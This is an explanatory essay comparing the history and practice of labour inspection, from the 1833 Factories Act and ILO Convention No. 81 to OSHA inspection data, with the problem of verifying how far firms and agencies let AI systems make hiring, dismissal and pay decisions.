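# Checking compliance: labour inspection compared with detecting how far firms and agencies hand decisions to AI

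## Labour inspection and handing decisions to AI: what each means

In labour inspection, public officials visit workplaces to check that employers obey the law on matters such as hours, wages, child labour and safety. Most states have agreed by treaty to maintain a labour inspectorate. No inspectorate has a comparable routine for finding out how far firms and government agencies let artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide whom to hire, dismiss or pay. In both cases an outsider must find out what happens inside an organisation whose managers may prefer to keep it private, but the evidence is found in very different places.

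On 23 January 2024, investigators from the US Department of Labor returned to Tuff Torq's factory in Morristown, Tennessee, which makes components for outdoor power equipment. They saw a child operating a power-driven hoist, which US law bans for anyone under 18. The investigation had begun months earlier, but the department said it found clear evidence that day, in a press release quoted by The Blaze in *Oppressive child labor*. It found ten children at the plant in all.

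For the second visit, suppose that a law allows only humans to decide dismissals, and that an inspector goes to the head office of a retail chain. A manager there has a list of forty employees on screen. An AI system has selected them for dismissal using sales figures, absence records and customer ratings, and the manager approves each one with a click.

In Morristown the investigators needed to know what job the child was doing and how old the child was. They could see the job, and a birth certificate can establish the age. In the head office the inspector has only seen the manager click forty times. The manager may have spent the previous week studying the forty files and agreed with the system on each, or may never have opened one. The clicks look the same either way. If there was a breach, it was that nobody reviewed the files properly before the inspector arrived.

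Many firms already have tools for algorithmic management, which means using software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or punish workers. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* summarises a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries, which found that 90 per cent of US managers worked in firms with at least one such tool. The average in the European countries surveyed was 79 per cent. These figures don't measure how many decisions firms leave to the tools.

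### Convention No. 81

The Treaty of Versailles created the International Labour Organization (ILO) and called on every state to provide for a system of inspection. The ILO has 187 member states, according to EZA, a European network of workers' organisations. Representatives of governments, employers and workers together adopt its conventions, which are treaties that bind only the states that ratify them. To ratify a convention, a state formally accepts it and registers the acceptance with the ILO. The state then reports periodically on how it applies the convention, and a committee of independent experts examines the reports, as ITCILO's *Introduction to Conventions and Recommendations* explains.

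The most relevant treaty is the ILO's *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947 (No. 81)*. Article 12 sets out inspectors' main powers. Inspectors with proper credentials may enter any workplace liable to inspection freely, without notice, at any hour of the day or night. They may carry out any examination, test or enquiry they consider necessary, including questioning the employer or staff alone, demanding documents, and taking away samples of materials and substances for analysis. They normally tell the employer that they are there, but may choose not to if it would hinder the inspection.

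In its *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022), the ILO advises that visits should generally be unannounced. It considers national laws that require prior notice to the employer, or another agency's consent, incompatible with the power of entry in the convention. The guidelines are not binding.

Article 15 protects people who complain by requiring inspectors to keep the source of a complaint absolutely confidential and to give the employer no hint that a complaint led to the visit. The second duty matters as much as the first, because in a workshop of six people an employer who knew of a complaint could often guess who made it. Article 16 requires visits to be as frequent and thorough as needed to apply the law effectively, but it sets no number of visits. Under Article 17 offenders face prompt legal proceedings without previous warning, though the inspector may choose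 to warn or advise them instead. Article 18 calls for adequate penalties, including for obstructing an inspector. Article 13 provides for orders that take effect immediately when danger to health or safety is imminent.

Nepal became the 152nd state to ratify the convention on 7 August 2026, according to Diplomat Nepal's *Nepal Deposits Instruments of Ratification of the Labour Inspection Convention* (2026). UNHCR's *ILO Convention C081*, a country-by-country table from November 2024, lists the United States, China and Mexico as non-parties. The investigators in Morristown were therefore working under US law alone, so a state can evidently run inspections without ratifying the treaty.

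The convention obliges a state to enforce whatever protective rules national law already makes its inspectors responsible for. It sets no minimum age or maximum working week and lists no dangerous machines. National law also sets the size of the penalties and may exempt mining and transport. A state may exclude Part II, which covers commercial workplaces. Sixteen have done so, including the United Kingdom, India, Australia and New Zealand, according to *Convention concerning labour inspection in industry and commerce* on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. For those states the treaty duty covers only industry, so the retail chain's head office would fall outside it, whatever their domestic law provides.

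Inspectors face two further limits in the case of the manager with the forty names. First, their explicit power to demand documents covers only those that national law requires the employer to keep. If no law requires the chain to record how long its manager spent on each file, the inspector can ask for such a record, but the chain can lawfully reply that none exists. Second, the ILO advises governments against giving labour inspectors responsibilities in other areas of regulation. Their remit can include a dismissal, as a matter of worker protection, but not a bank's refusal of a loan or an agency's refusal of a benefit, even if the same kind of software produced all three decisions. Inspectors can still use Article 3 to report abuses that existing law does not cover to the authorities.

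### Four steps of delegation

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system determine the content of a decision, whether or not a person signs it. Organisations start doing this gradually. A recruiter at a haulage company, for example, might have to deal with 400 applications for ten warehouse jobs.

1. The AI informs. It copies each applicant's experience, licences and available shifts into a table. The recruiter reads the table and picks the people to interview.
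2. The AI recommends. It scores all 400 and proposes thirty for interview, and the recruiter accepts the list or changes it.
3. The AI acts unless stopped. It prepares rejections for the other 370 and sends them at six on Friday evening, except for any that the recruiter holds back.
4. The AI acts alone. It invites, rejects and makes offers, and the recruiter gets a monthly count.

At the fourth step the company has delegated every one of these decisions, and at the third it has delegated each rejection that the recruiter does not look at. At the second step, the extent of delegation depends on what the recruiter does with the list. A recruiter who reads the applications and rewrites the list is making the decision. But if the recruiter rubber-stamps the list, approving all thirty names without examining them, the company has handed over as much as at the fourth step, even though the recruiter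 keeps the formal right to decide. Even at the first step, if the table has no column for licences from abroad, some qualified drivers will be excluded without anybody having chosen to exclude them.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this one to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, by the role left to the user. The roles range from an "operator", who directs the work, to an "observer", who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency switch. One level below the observer is the "approver", whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a risky point or needs permission. The framework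 lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for that level, and the manager with the forty names has the same problem.

A firm's own rules do not settle which step it is on. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an AI system can do from the autonomy an organisation allows it, and holds the organisation accountable for the authority it delegates. This distinction is useful to an inspector because permission can be written down. But even if the haulage company's policy permits only recommendations, the recruiter may accept every list unread. An inspector would therefore also have to check what happens in practice, which is harder to see than capability or permission.

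The amount of work an AI does is also a poor guide to how much it decides. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, separates execution (how much of the task the AI performs) from collaboration (how far the human stays involved) and leadership (how far the AI directs the activity). Participants often described arrangements in which the AI would do substantial parts of a job while a human kept authority at the important points. The four steps above mostly track leadership. An AI that summarises all 400 applications may settle very little if the recruiter still makes the choice. A one-line filter that discards everyone without a forklift licence may settle most of the outcome with almost no work. Hours saved, or the share of tasks that AI touches, would therefore be poor proxies (easily measured stand-ins) for delegation.

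### What insiders know and what an outsider can prove

The recruiter knows whether she reads the applications, and the colleague at the next desk probably knows too. A fact like this is known, but it becomes provable only when an outsider with no reason to trust the company can establish it from evidence the company could not easily have arranged.

Child labour can stay hidden from outsiders for a long time, even though everyone on the factory floor may know a child's age. Sometimes an accident exposes it. In May 2024 a 16-year-old lost the tip of a thumb while operating a metal forming machine at Fostermation, a manufacturer in Meadville, Pennsylvania. The US Department of Labor investigated the injury and found child labour and safety violations, and the company paid nearly $65,000 in penalties. An injury is evidence that outsiders can examine. When a program rejects a driver's job application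 that no person has read, it leaves no comparable evidence, and the driver gets the same e-mail as if a person had decided.

Outsiders can at least try out an AI product that is on public sale, but they can't try out a screening tool behind a company login. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly states that the capabilities of systems an AI developer keeps secret and uses only internally are harder to monitor than those of systems it has deployed externally.

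### The parts of a verification system

Any arrangement for turning known facts into provable ones needs roughly the same parts, whether the subject is child labour or AI.

- It needs a checkable rule, one that lets two inspectors with the same evidence reach the same answer. "Nobody under 18 on this hoist" passes. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires digital labour platforms to offer workers a review of certain automated decisions, such as the closing of an account, with "appropriate human involvement", and it does not define "appropriate". A sharper rule can miss its target. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation deals with decisions based solely on automated processing, so a human participant may take a case outside it even where the algorithm weighed heavily, as Wolters Kluwer notes.
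- Inspectors need access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give states 24 hours to open a suspected site, during which officials could watch it and inspect anyone leaving. That may well do for a data centre, which nobody can easily empty in a day. A company could change the approval settings in its hiring software within minutes, so for delegation the no-notice entry of Convention No. 81 looks like the better model.
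- Records show what happened when no inspector was present. For working hours that means registers. For AI it would mean logs, automatic and time-stamped records of what a system or its user did.
- Witnesses supply what the records leave out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates whistleblowers, who reveal a violation on purpose, from employees who let one slip in an interview, and adds national intelligence services, which can work without the inspected party's cooperation. The last channel has mattered in practice: the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies, when its own work had not found them.
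- Tests produce evidence that did not exist before the visit. Article 12 provides for samples of materials and substances. Human review, meaning a person's examination of an AI output, would need another kind of test, such as slipping known errors into the reviewer's normal work.
- Inspectors have to be independent, sufficiently numerous and able to understand what they are looking at. Convention No. 81 asks states to associate specialists in medicine, engineering, electricity and chemistry with the work. Its list is open-ended, so software specialists could join them.

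These parts matter because obeying a limit on delegation costs money. A haulage company that pays a recruiter to read 400 applications has an expense that a competitor avoids by rubber-stamping an AI's decisions. If nobody can tell the two apart, the law puts the company that obeys it at a disadvantage, and its managers have a reason to stop obeying. Governments bound by a treaty on AI delegation would face the same temptation, and labour inspection is a less helpful model for them than it first seems. Under Convention No. 81, each state inspects its own workplaces and publishes an annual report on the results. The ILO encourages inspectorates to cooperate across borders, including through joint inspections, but the convention does not entitle one state's inspectors to enter another's factories. On this model, a government that suspected a rival of breaking the treaty would rely largely on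 the rival's own inspectors.

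## How working hours, children's ages and workplace hazards became checkable

The first British factory inspectors, appointed in 1833, could not check a child's age against a birth certificate, as the investigators in Morristown could have, because England only began to require the registration of births in 1837. They also had no reliable way to add up a child's working hours. Labour inspection now looks easier than checking AI delegation, and much of the reason is nearly two centuries of changes to laws, paperwork and instruments.

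### Hours in the mills

The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* covered textile mills that ran on steam, water or other mechanical power. Nobody under 18 could work more than twelve hours a day. Most mills could employ younger children for at most nine hours a day and 48 hours a week, a limit that was extended to all children under thirteen by 1836. The hours could fall anywhere between 5.30 am and 8.30 pm. Four inspectors enforced the Act and could enter a mill whenever it was running, day or night.

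Nobody can see a breach of a daily limit on working hours at any one moment, because it depends on the total hours worked that day. A boy at a spinning machine at four in the afternoon may be in his seventh hour or his eleventh. Neighbours and rival manufacturers could detect night work from a mill's lit windows, but they couldn't count a child's hours. Leonard Horner, an inspector from 1833 to 1859, mostly in Lancashire (Martin, *Leonard Horner*), told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that "the lights in the window" would give away night work but not the overworking of children (Hutchins and Harrison, *A History of Factory Legislation*, 1903).

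The permitted period lasted fifteen hours. A sixteen-year-old's twelve hours of work and ninety minutes of meals left an hour and a half to spare. Some owners used this time to run the "relay system". They sent workers out of the mill and called them back at different times, and they staggered the meals, so that a full set of workers was never in the same room. If an inspector asked about a missing girl, the overseer could answer that she was at breakfast. To prove otherwise, the inspector would have had to follow her and every other worker all day.

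Parliament tried to stop this in 1844. It ruled that every protected worker's day began when the first of them started in the morning, and that young people and women had to take their meals at the same time. A public clock approved by the inspectors would settle arguments about the time. But in 1847 Parliament cut the daily limit for young people and women to ten hours and kept the fifteen-hour period, so the slack grew to three and a half hours. R. W. Cooke-Taylor, a factory inspector, called the failure to fix when the hours were to be worked a "fatal defect", as quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*.

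Relays had returned by 1849, when Horner reported that 114 mills in his district were working women and young people in shifts, generally between 6 a.m. and 7.30 p.m. A correspondent from Stalybridge described a factory with 335 people on relays. The managers sent them out at odd times, in any weather, to keep each person's total at ten hours, although some lived two miles away. The manager of one of Manchester's largest mills told Horner that if the law allowed relays, the mills could defy twenty inspectors. He was probably right, since even twenty inspectors could not have added up each person's hours. Prosecution didn't help much either. Mill owners often sat as magistrates and dismissed the cases, and in 1850 the Court of Exchequer held that the wording of the 1844 Act did not prohibit relays, even though it suspected that Parliament had meant to prohibit them.

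The Act of 1850 allowed women and young people to work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals, and required them to stop at 2 p.m. on Saturdays. Ten and a half hours of work plus the meals now filled the twelve hours, with no time left over. Finding a woman at her loom at 7:30 p.m. was therefore evidence of a breach, however short her day had been.

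In exchange for this clarity, the legal working week went up by two hours. Lord Ashley, who led the campaign for shorter hours in Parliament, accepted the compromise, and some of his allies considered him a traitor for it. Parliament also left children out of the new rule. Inspectors soon found 257 mills using 3,742 children to assist the men after the women and young people had gone home, and an Act of 1853 put children on the same fixed day.

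### Posted hours

Setting the same working hours for a whole country suits cotton mills better than bakeries. The ILO's *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919* kept the idea of fixed hours but let each employer choose them. It limits work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 a week, with exceptions. Under Article 8, the employer must post a notice of when work and rest breaks begin and end, and record permitted extra hours. Employing anyone outside the posted hours is an offence in itself.

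Suppose a furniture workshop posts hours of 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Saturday, with an hour for lunch, which makes a 48-hour week. One machinist also stays until 8 p.m. on four evenings, bringing her week to 60 hours. To prove the 60 hours, an inspector needs to know when she started and finished work, and when her break began and ended, on each of the six days. The employer can dispute any of these 24 times, and could claim that she came in at eleven on Tuesday or took a two-hour lunch on Friday.

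A single sighting of someone working outside the posted hours is enough to prove a breach. If the notice sets the end of work at five and the inspector finds a machinist at the saw at eight on Thursday evening, her hours on other days don't matter. The owner can plead a permitted exception, such as an urgent repair, but permitted extra hours have to be in the record. If the record is blank, the owner has broken either the rule on posted hours or the rule on records, and the inspector doesn't need to work out which.

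### Hours that vary

Posted hours are little use for checking a lorry driver, who may be in another country at eight in the evening. Inspectors instead use the tachograph, which records a vehicle's speed and distance against the time. EU law requires one in most heavy lorries, and a roadside inspector can use it to reconstruct earlier days as well as the current one. The tachograph detects movement automatically, but the record is weakest when the lorry is parked, because it then relies on the driver to indicate whether he is resting or unloading crates.

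In a case before the EU's highest court in 2019, a Spanish trade union wanted Deutsche Bank's Spanish company to record its staff's daily hours. The bank replied that Spanish law required a record of overtime only, but nobody can identify overtime without knowing the normal hours. The Spanish court that referred the case reported that 53.7 per cent of overtime hours in Spain went unrecorded, according to the press release *Member States must require employers to set up a system* (2019) from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The judges ruled that member states must require employers to set up an "objective, reliable and accessible" system to measure each worker's daily hours, but left the form of the system to each state.

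The union could have tried to reconstruct the hours from witness statements, e-mails and data from phones or computers, but the judges found such evidence inadequate for establishing the hours worked, according to 3PB's *The CJEU decision in Federación de Servicios de Comisiones Obreras*, a note by a barristers' chambers. A bank's computers record plenty of its employees' activity in the evening, but an e-mail sent at 9 p.m. is little evidence of whether the sender was working during the three hours before it.

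Greece has gone further with a digital work card that registers working time as it happens and passes the data to a government system called Ergani II, as the European Labour Authority explains in *The Hellenic digital labour card* (2024). Employers therefore have less opportunity to falsify a week's hours afterwards. The government has introduced the card sector by sector, and a decision of 29 June 2026 made it compulsory in more sectors, according to EY's *Ministerial Decision 18047/2026* (2026).

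In the sectors that already used the card, employers declared 2.45 million more hours of overtime in 2025 than in 2024, a rise of 53 per cent, according to ministry figures in To Vima's *Digital Work Card Set for Nationwide Rollout in Greece by 2026*. In tourism the increase in May 2025 was 1,055 per cent, as Protothema reported in *Significant rise in declared overtime in May* (2025). An increase that large is possible only from a very low starting point. Tourism employers declared roughly 1,280 hours in March 2024 and 9,453 in March 2025, when the card became compulsory for them, according to figures from Parapolitika.

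Some of the increase is probably overtime that people were already working but employers had not declared, which the government wanted to bring to light. A busier season would also raise the figure, though hardly sevenfold. Declared overtime is only a proxy, and settling the matter would require a figure for overtime that is still undeclared, which nobody has. To Vima's *Digital work card* reports that labour violations and undeclared employment remain widespread despite the card. A waiter whom the restaurant has never registered has no card to swipe, so the system does not record his hours.

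### Children's ages

An inspector checking for child labour cannot see a child's date of birth. Some parents in the 1830s did not know it, and others added a year or two to the child's age because they needed the wage. Baptismal certificates were weak evidence, and families produced pages from their Bibles with obvious alterations. Parliament had foreseen some of these problems. The 1833 Act banned children under nine from most textile mills, but instead of proof of age it required the owner to hold a certificate from a surgeon or physician that the child had "the ordinary Strength and Appearance" of a nine-year-old.

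Inspectors soon received certificates from cow-doctors and dentists. Qualified surgeons often depended on the mill owners and their workers for business. A boy in Glasgow collected certificates from one doctor after another and sold them for a shilling or two each. Families also sent an older child to the examination in a younger one's name. In his 1837 pamphlet *The Teeth a Test of Age*, Edwin Saunders gives the example of thirteen-year-old Sarah, who obtains a certificate for her ten-year-old sister Jane.

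Horner told his surgeons to judge age by height as well. A child normally had to measure at least 3 feet 10 inches (117 cm) to count as nine, and a little over 4 feet 3 inches to count as thirteen. Different surgeons could measure height consistently, but it was not a reliable guide to age. Two other contemporary investigators put the average height of a twelve-year-old at more than 4 feet 5 inches, so on their figures the typical child of twelve would have passed for thirteen. Parents also stuffed cotton into their children's stockings, which could add an inch or more.

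Horner also allowed surgeons to certify as thirteen a child they knew to be twelve, if the child was unusually well developed, so physical development, which had been a stand-in for age, could now override it. He thought strength mattered more than age. Saunders objected that this defeated the purpose of the Act, because a tall child who was still growing fast might need more rest than a short one.

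Saunders, a London dentist, proposed judging age by teeth instead. Teeth come through in a fairly regular order, illness has little effect on them, and parents cannot fake them. He examined over a thousand children in London schools. An anonymous review of 1838, also headed *The Teeth a Test of Age*, gives the results. Of 708 children aged nine, the test placed 530 (75 per cent) at nine, 126 at eight and a half and 52 at eight. It placed 294 of 338 thirteen-year-olds (87 per cent) at the right age. Saunders reached the figure of 530 by counting all four relevant teeth as through if three of them were. Without that generous rule, the test placed only 389 of the nine-year-olds at the right age. Data that others collected later generally supported him, according to *The Teeth from a Medico-Legal Aspect* (1883).

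These figures show how many nine-year-olds the test would have kept out of work by mistake. An inspector would mainly want to know how many eight-year-olds it would have let in, but the results in the review don't cover that age. The test also wouldn't have stopped Sarah from taking it in Jane's place.

UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844* dealt with the fraud by controlling who could issue certificates. Inspectors appointed the certifying surgeons, and nobody with a stake in a factory could be one. A certificate from any other doctor was valid only if a magistrate signed it with the child present. The mill also had to enter the worker's name and first day of employment in a register before the work began. Before the Act, the Manchester inspector had advised his surgeons to keep duplicates of their certificates and compare them with the children actually at the machines, to catch the older-sister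 trick.

Birth registration began in 1837 and only slowly provided better evidence, since children registered that year turned nine in 1846 and thirteen in 1850. Even with a birth certificate, someone still has to show that the child is the person named on it. Dentists in Illinois were discussing this problem decades later. B. F. Bell of Aurora proposed that they certify the ages of working children from their teeth, according to *Indents*, which pointed out that a doctor cannot always swear that the child at work is the one whose birth he attended.

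The modern international rule combines the two kinds of paper. Article 9 of the ILO's Minimum Age Convention, 1973 (No. 138), provides for employers to keep registers or other documents with the names and ages, or dates of birth, of their workers under 18, "duly certified wherever possible". An inspector can compare the list with the people on the shop floor. If a young worker isn't listed, the inspector has a reason to ask questions even before anyone has established the worker's age.

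### Guards, noise and dust

A missing machine guard is the easiest breach to find because the machine stays in place and the gap is visible. The 1844 Act required mill owners to fence dangerous machinery securely and made it a criminal offence not to, as UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* explains.

Even here people disagreed about what counted as a hazard. The horizontal shafts that carried power through a mill often ran near the ceiling. Owners maintained that a shaft more than seven feet up was out of reach and needed no fence, but such shafts killed or maimed people who climbed up to oil the couplings or whitewash the walls. For nine years nobody fully enforced the fencing rule. In January 1854 the inspectors announced that they would require fences on all shafts. The owners complained to the Home Secretary, Lord Palmerston, who had the announcement suspended. A year later the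 inspectors demanded a permanent casing on every shaft within seven feet of the floor and a "secure" fence on higher ones, without defining "secure". Anyone could check the seven-foot limit with a tape measure, but shafts above it were still dangerous.

Noise and dust are harder to check, because the harm builds up over years and an inspector may find nothing wrong on a given morning. The law therefore limits exposure over a working day, and somebody has to measure that exposure. For dust, a specialist fits the worker with a small pump that draws air through a filter throughout the shift, then sends the filter to a laboratory.

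For noise the arithmetic is less obvious. Take a metalworker who grinds castings for two hours at 95 decibels and spends the other six hours of the shift at 80 decibels. The plain average is about 84, but decibels can't be averaged like that, because every 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy. The calculation goes like this:

1. Call the energy of one hour at 80 decibels one unit. An hour at 95 decibels, which is 15 decibels louder, contains 10^1.5, or about 31.6 units.
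2. Two hours of grinding make 63.2 units and six quieter hours make 6, so the shift comes to 69.2.
3. Spread over eight hours, that is 8.65 units an hour.
4. Converted back, 80 + 10 × log₁₀(8.65) gives about 89.4 decibels.

The EU's limit for an eight-hour day is 87 decibels, after allowing for any ear protection. Without protection, this worker exceeds the limit, and the two hours of grinding account for more than 90 per cent of the exposure. An inspector who arrives during the quiet part of the shift will measure 80 decibels and find nothing wrong. A reading of 95 during the grinding doesn't prove a breach either, since ten minutes at that level would be well within the limit. To measure the full day's exposure, the worker has to wear a meter for the whole shift.

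The same shift would be legal under the main US limit, which allows four hours at 95 decibels and disregards anything below 90, so two hours of grinding use up half the permitted dose. The risk to the metalworker's hearing is no lower than in Germany. An exposure limit is checkable because a regulator has decided how to turn a day of changing noise into one number, and regulators use different methods to do so.

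### Replacing a hidden fact with a visible one

In several of these cases, lawmakers let inspectors check something they could see instead of proving the fact that mattered. Being at a loom after closing time stood in for overwork, and a certificate stood in for age. Tachographs and noise meters instead measure the original fact, automatically adding up driving time or noise exposure, which is necessary when the work has no fixed place or time.

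A stand-in for the fact an inspector needs to check is weak if owners can easily explain it away. Under the 1844 Act, anyone found in a factory counted as employed there "unless the contrary shall be proved". By the late 1850s some owners were keeping their workers a few minutes past closing time or cutting into their meals, which could gain them an extra month of work over a year. Horner reported that they posted lookouts and stopped the engine when an inspector came into view. The stopped engine then served as proof that nobody was working. The 1833 Act had a better arrangement for older children without a certificate of age. The owner escaped the penalty only if the inspector or magistrate was satisfied that the worker was old enough. This defence depended on the worker's actual age, which the owner was better placed than the inspector to find out.

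Stand-ins also catch people who have done no harm. A woman who came in at noon and left at half past seven broke the fixed-day rule even though she had worked a short day. The factory workers themselves wanted the most visible stand-in, which the MP John Cobbett proposed in 1853: every mill should stop its engine from 5.30 in the afternoon until six the next morning. Anyone in the street could have checked that without knowing any worker's name or age. Cobbett said openly that he also meant to limit the hours of adult men, which Parliament was unwilling to do, and he had to withdraw the bill. A visible limit on AI delegation could meet the same objection if it also restricted uses that nobody wanted to ban.

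Later British law kept both the limit on hours worked and its stand-in, a limit on when the work could be done. The Factories Act 1937 limited women and young people in factories to nine hours of work a day and 48 a week. It also required each day's work to fit within a period of at most eleven hours, starting no earlier than seven in the morning. An employer who had someone work ten hours within that period still broke the law, but an inspector again had to count the hours to detect it.

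## How much labour inspection finds and what it misses

An inspector has to be at the factory to see a missing machine guard or a child at a hoist, and most workplaces go many years without a visit. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the federal rules on safety at work, and many states run their own programmes under its supervision. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports 30,283 inspections by OSHA and 38,335 by the state programmes in the 2025 financial year. They had about 12 million workplaces to cover, according to the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, cited in *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026). That is about one inspection a year for every 175 workplaces.

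A workplace's chance of being inspected varies a great deal. OSHA made about half of its visits to construction sites and gives priority to complaints and fatal accidents, so a roofing company can expect an inspector much sooner than an insurance office can.

### When a fine is large enough to deter

Whether a small chance of a visit matters to an employer depends on what happens if the inspector does come. An employer who thinks only about money will comply with a rule if:

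chance of a visit × detection rate × fine > gain from the breach

The detection rate is the chance that an inspection finds a breach that exists. Suppose a furniture workshop saves $5,000 a year by not servicing its dust extractors. Inspectors visit 5 per cent of such workshops each year, and they notice faulty extractors on 60 per cent of their visits to workshops that have them.

1. The owner's chance of getting caught in any year is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3 per cent.
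2. The fine therefore costs the owner, on average, 3 per cent of its amount per year.
3. For that to exceed $5,000, the fine has to be more than 5,000 ÷ 0.03, or about $167,000.

At these odds, a $100,000 fine costs the owner of a small workshop an average of $3,000 a year and leaves him $2,000 better off for breaking the rule. If the chance of a visit were the US average of 0.6 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the fine would have to be almost $1.5 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable.

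The detection rate matters just as much as the number of visits. If inspectors noticed only one faulty extractor in ten, the necessary fine in the original example would rise from $167,000 to $1 million. An inspector who watches a manager click to approve forty dismissals may be even less likely to find out whether the manager read the files, and more visits of the same kind would help little.

Governments cannot always raise the fine as high as the formula requires. A workshop worth $80,000 cannot pay $167,000, and once a fine is large enough to bankrupt an employer, raising it further does not deter it any more. Courts may also be reluctant to impose a penalty more than thirty times the gain. But many employers obey the law because they think they should, or because they overestimate the risk, so actual compliance can be much higher than the formula predicts.

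The ILO's *Effective enforcement of labour standards* (2026) suggests an "enforceability test" for new rules. Legislators would ask whether a rule is clear, whether anyone can verify compliance in practice, whether the authorities have the powers and resources to do so, and whether the sanctions are fair but strong enough to deter violations.

### How many inspectors there are

Convention No. 81 requires a "sufficient number" of inspectors but does not define "sufficient". The ILO's *Strategies and practice for labour inspection* (2006) gave benchmarks of one inspector for every 10,000 workers in industrial market economies, 15,000 in industrialising economies, 20,000 in transition economies and 40,000 in less developed countries. Many countries did not meet these benchmarks.

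The United States expected to have about 1,720 federal and state safety inspectors in 2026, or one for every 84,000 workers, according to a government audit summarised by AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. It would need more than eight times as many to reach the benchmark of one per 10,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, because the benchmark covers labour inspectors of every kind and the US has separate investigators for wages and child labour. OSHA, the federal safety agency, lost more than 180 inspectors in the year to September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026), although its head wants to fill the vacancies.

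OSHA planned 20,855 federal inspections for the 2026 financial year, 31 per cent fewer than it carried out the year before. The deepest planned cut is to health inspections, from 5,026 to 2,086. These cover hazards such as noise and dust, where a quick look is least likely to reveal a breach. The agency's plans for 2027 would also let employers respond to certain complaints before an inspector visits, which gives them time to fix a breach, such as a missing machine guard, before the inspector can see it.

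The number of inspectors per worker varies widely in other countries. Armenia has had slightly more than one inspector per 10,000 employed people, according to DBnomics' *Inspectors per 10'000 employed persons* (2024), a copy of ILO data. On paper, that meets the strictest benchmark. Argentina had one for every 24,000 in its best recorded year and one for every 56,000 in its worst, but these figures come from a national plan for registering employment and may leave out some inspectors.

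The ILO no longer wants such ratios used as a benchmark on their own. In its 2022 guidelines, it objects that they ignore other factors in the convention, such as the number and size of workplaces. An inspector responsible for 10,000 workers in two car plants can get to know both plants well, but if those workers are spread across 2,500 cafés, visiting each café once takes about twelve years at four visits a week. The ILO also warns that when inspectors have to pay their own fares, some workplaces hardly ever get a visit.

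### What happens after a visit

It is hard to tell whether inspections make workplaces safer, because inspectors choose the dangerous ones. A simple comparison would show more injuries at inspected firms than at uninspected ones, making inspections look harmful. Researchers could avoid this problem in California, where inspectors chose some firms at random from high-injury industries.

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used these visits in a 2012 paper in *Science*. They matched each of 409 firms that inspectors had selected at random with a similar firm in the same industry and region that had not been inspected recently. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups between 1996 and 2006. Injuries fell by 9.5 per cent after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. They found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more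 likely to close. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* reviews their method and results.

The department rates this evidence as moderate. The inspectors chose firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list the inspectors chose from, so they had to assemble the comparison group themselves. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely.

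The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that avoided this weakness. OSHA used a lottery to decide which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and the researchers had records for all 13,251 workplaces, selected or not. Most were factories, warehouses, transport firms and nursing homes. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the selected workplaces had 3 per cent fewer injuries involving days off work than the others over the year of the inspection and the next three years. Inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the selected workplaces, so an actual inspection reduced these injuries by about 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection.

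This result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100, and the usual cutoff is 5 in 100. The estimate is also probably too low, because OSHA inspected 24 per cent of the lottery's losers within the following three years, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

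Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. They also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to send inspectors where their visits would prevent the most injuries. Sending them where the most injuries were predicted to occur would have prevented nearly as many.

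An average inspection under the federal programme cost OSHA about $3,400, so even on the lower estimate OSHA spent roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. That seems good value, but inspecting all 12 million US workplaces once a year at $3,400 each would cost about $41 billion, some 65 times OSHA's budget for 2026.

These experiments measure injuries and do not show how many breaches the inspectors missed. A visit may prevent accidents even if the inspector misses half of the hazards, because managers who expect another visit may check the machines themselves.

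### What publicity adds

The furniture workshop's calculation leaves out the cost of a bad reputation. Two OSHA regions already sent press releases to local news outlets and trade publications when a penalty exceeded a cutoff, and in 2009 OSHA extended this policy to more regions without announcing the change. The cutoff was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

A company with a $39,000 penalty, just below the cutoff for a press release, has probably behaved much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but the second is far more likely to appear in the local paper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity on nearby workplaces. It found that after a press release, other companies within about three miles had 73 per cent fewer violations at later inspections. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 per cent,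 so reading about a neighbour's fine appears to affect a company more than being inspected itself.

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The number is so large because one article reaches many employers. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) reports that similar workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improved three-quarters as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected them all.

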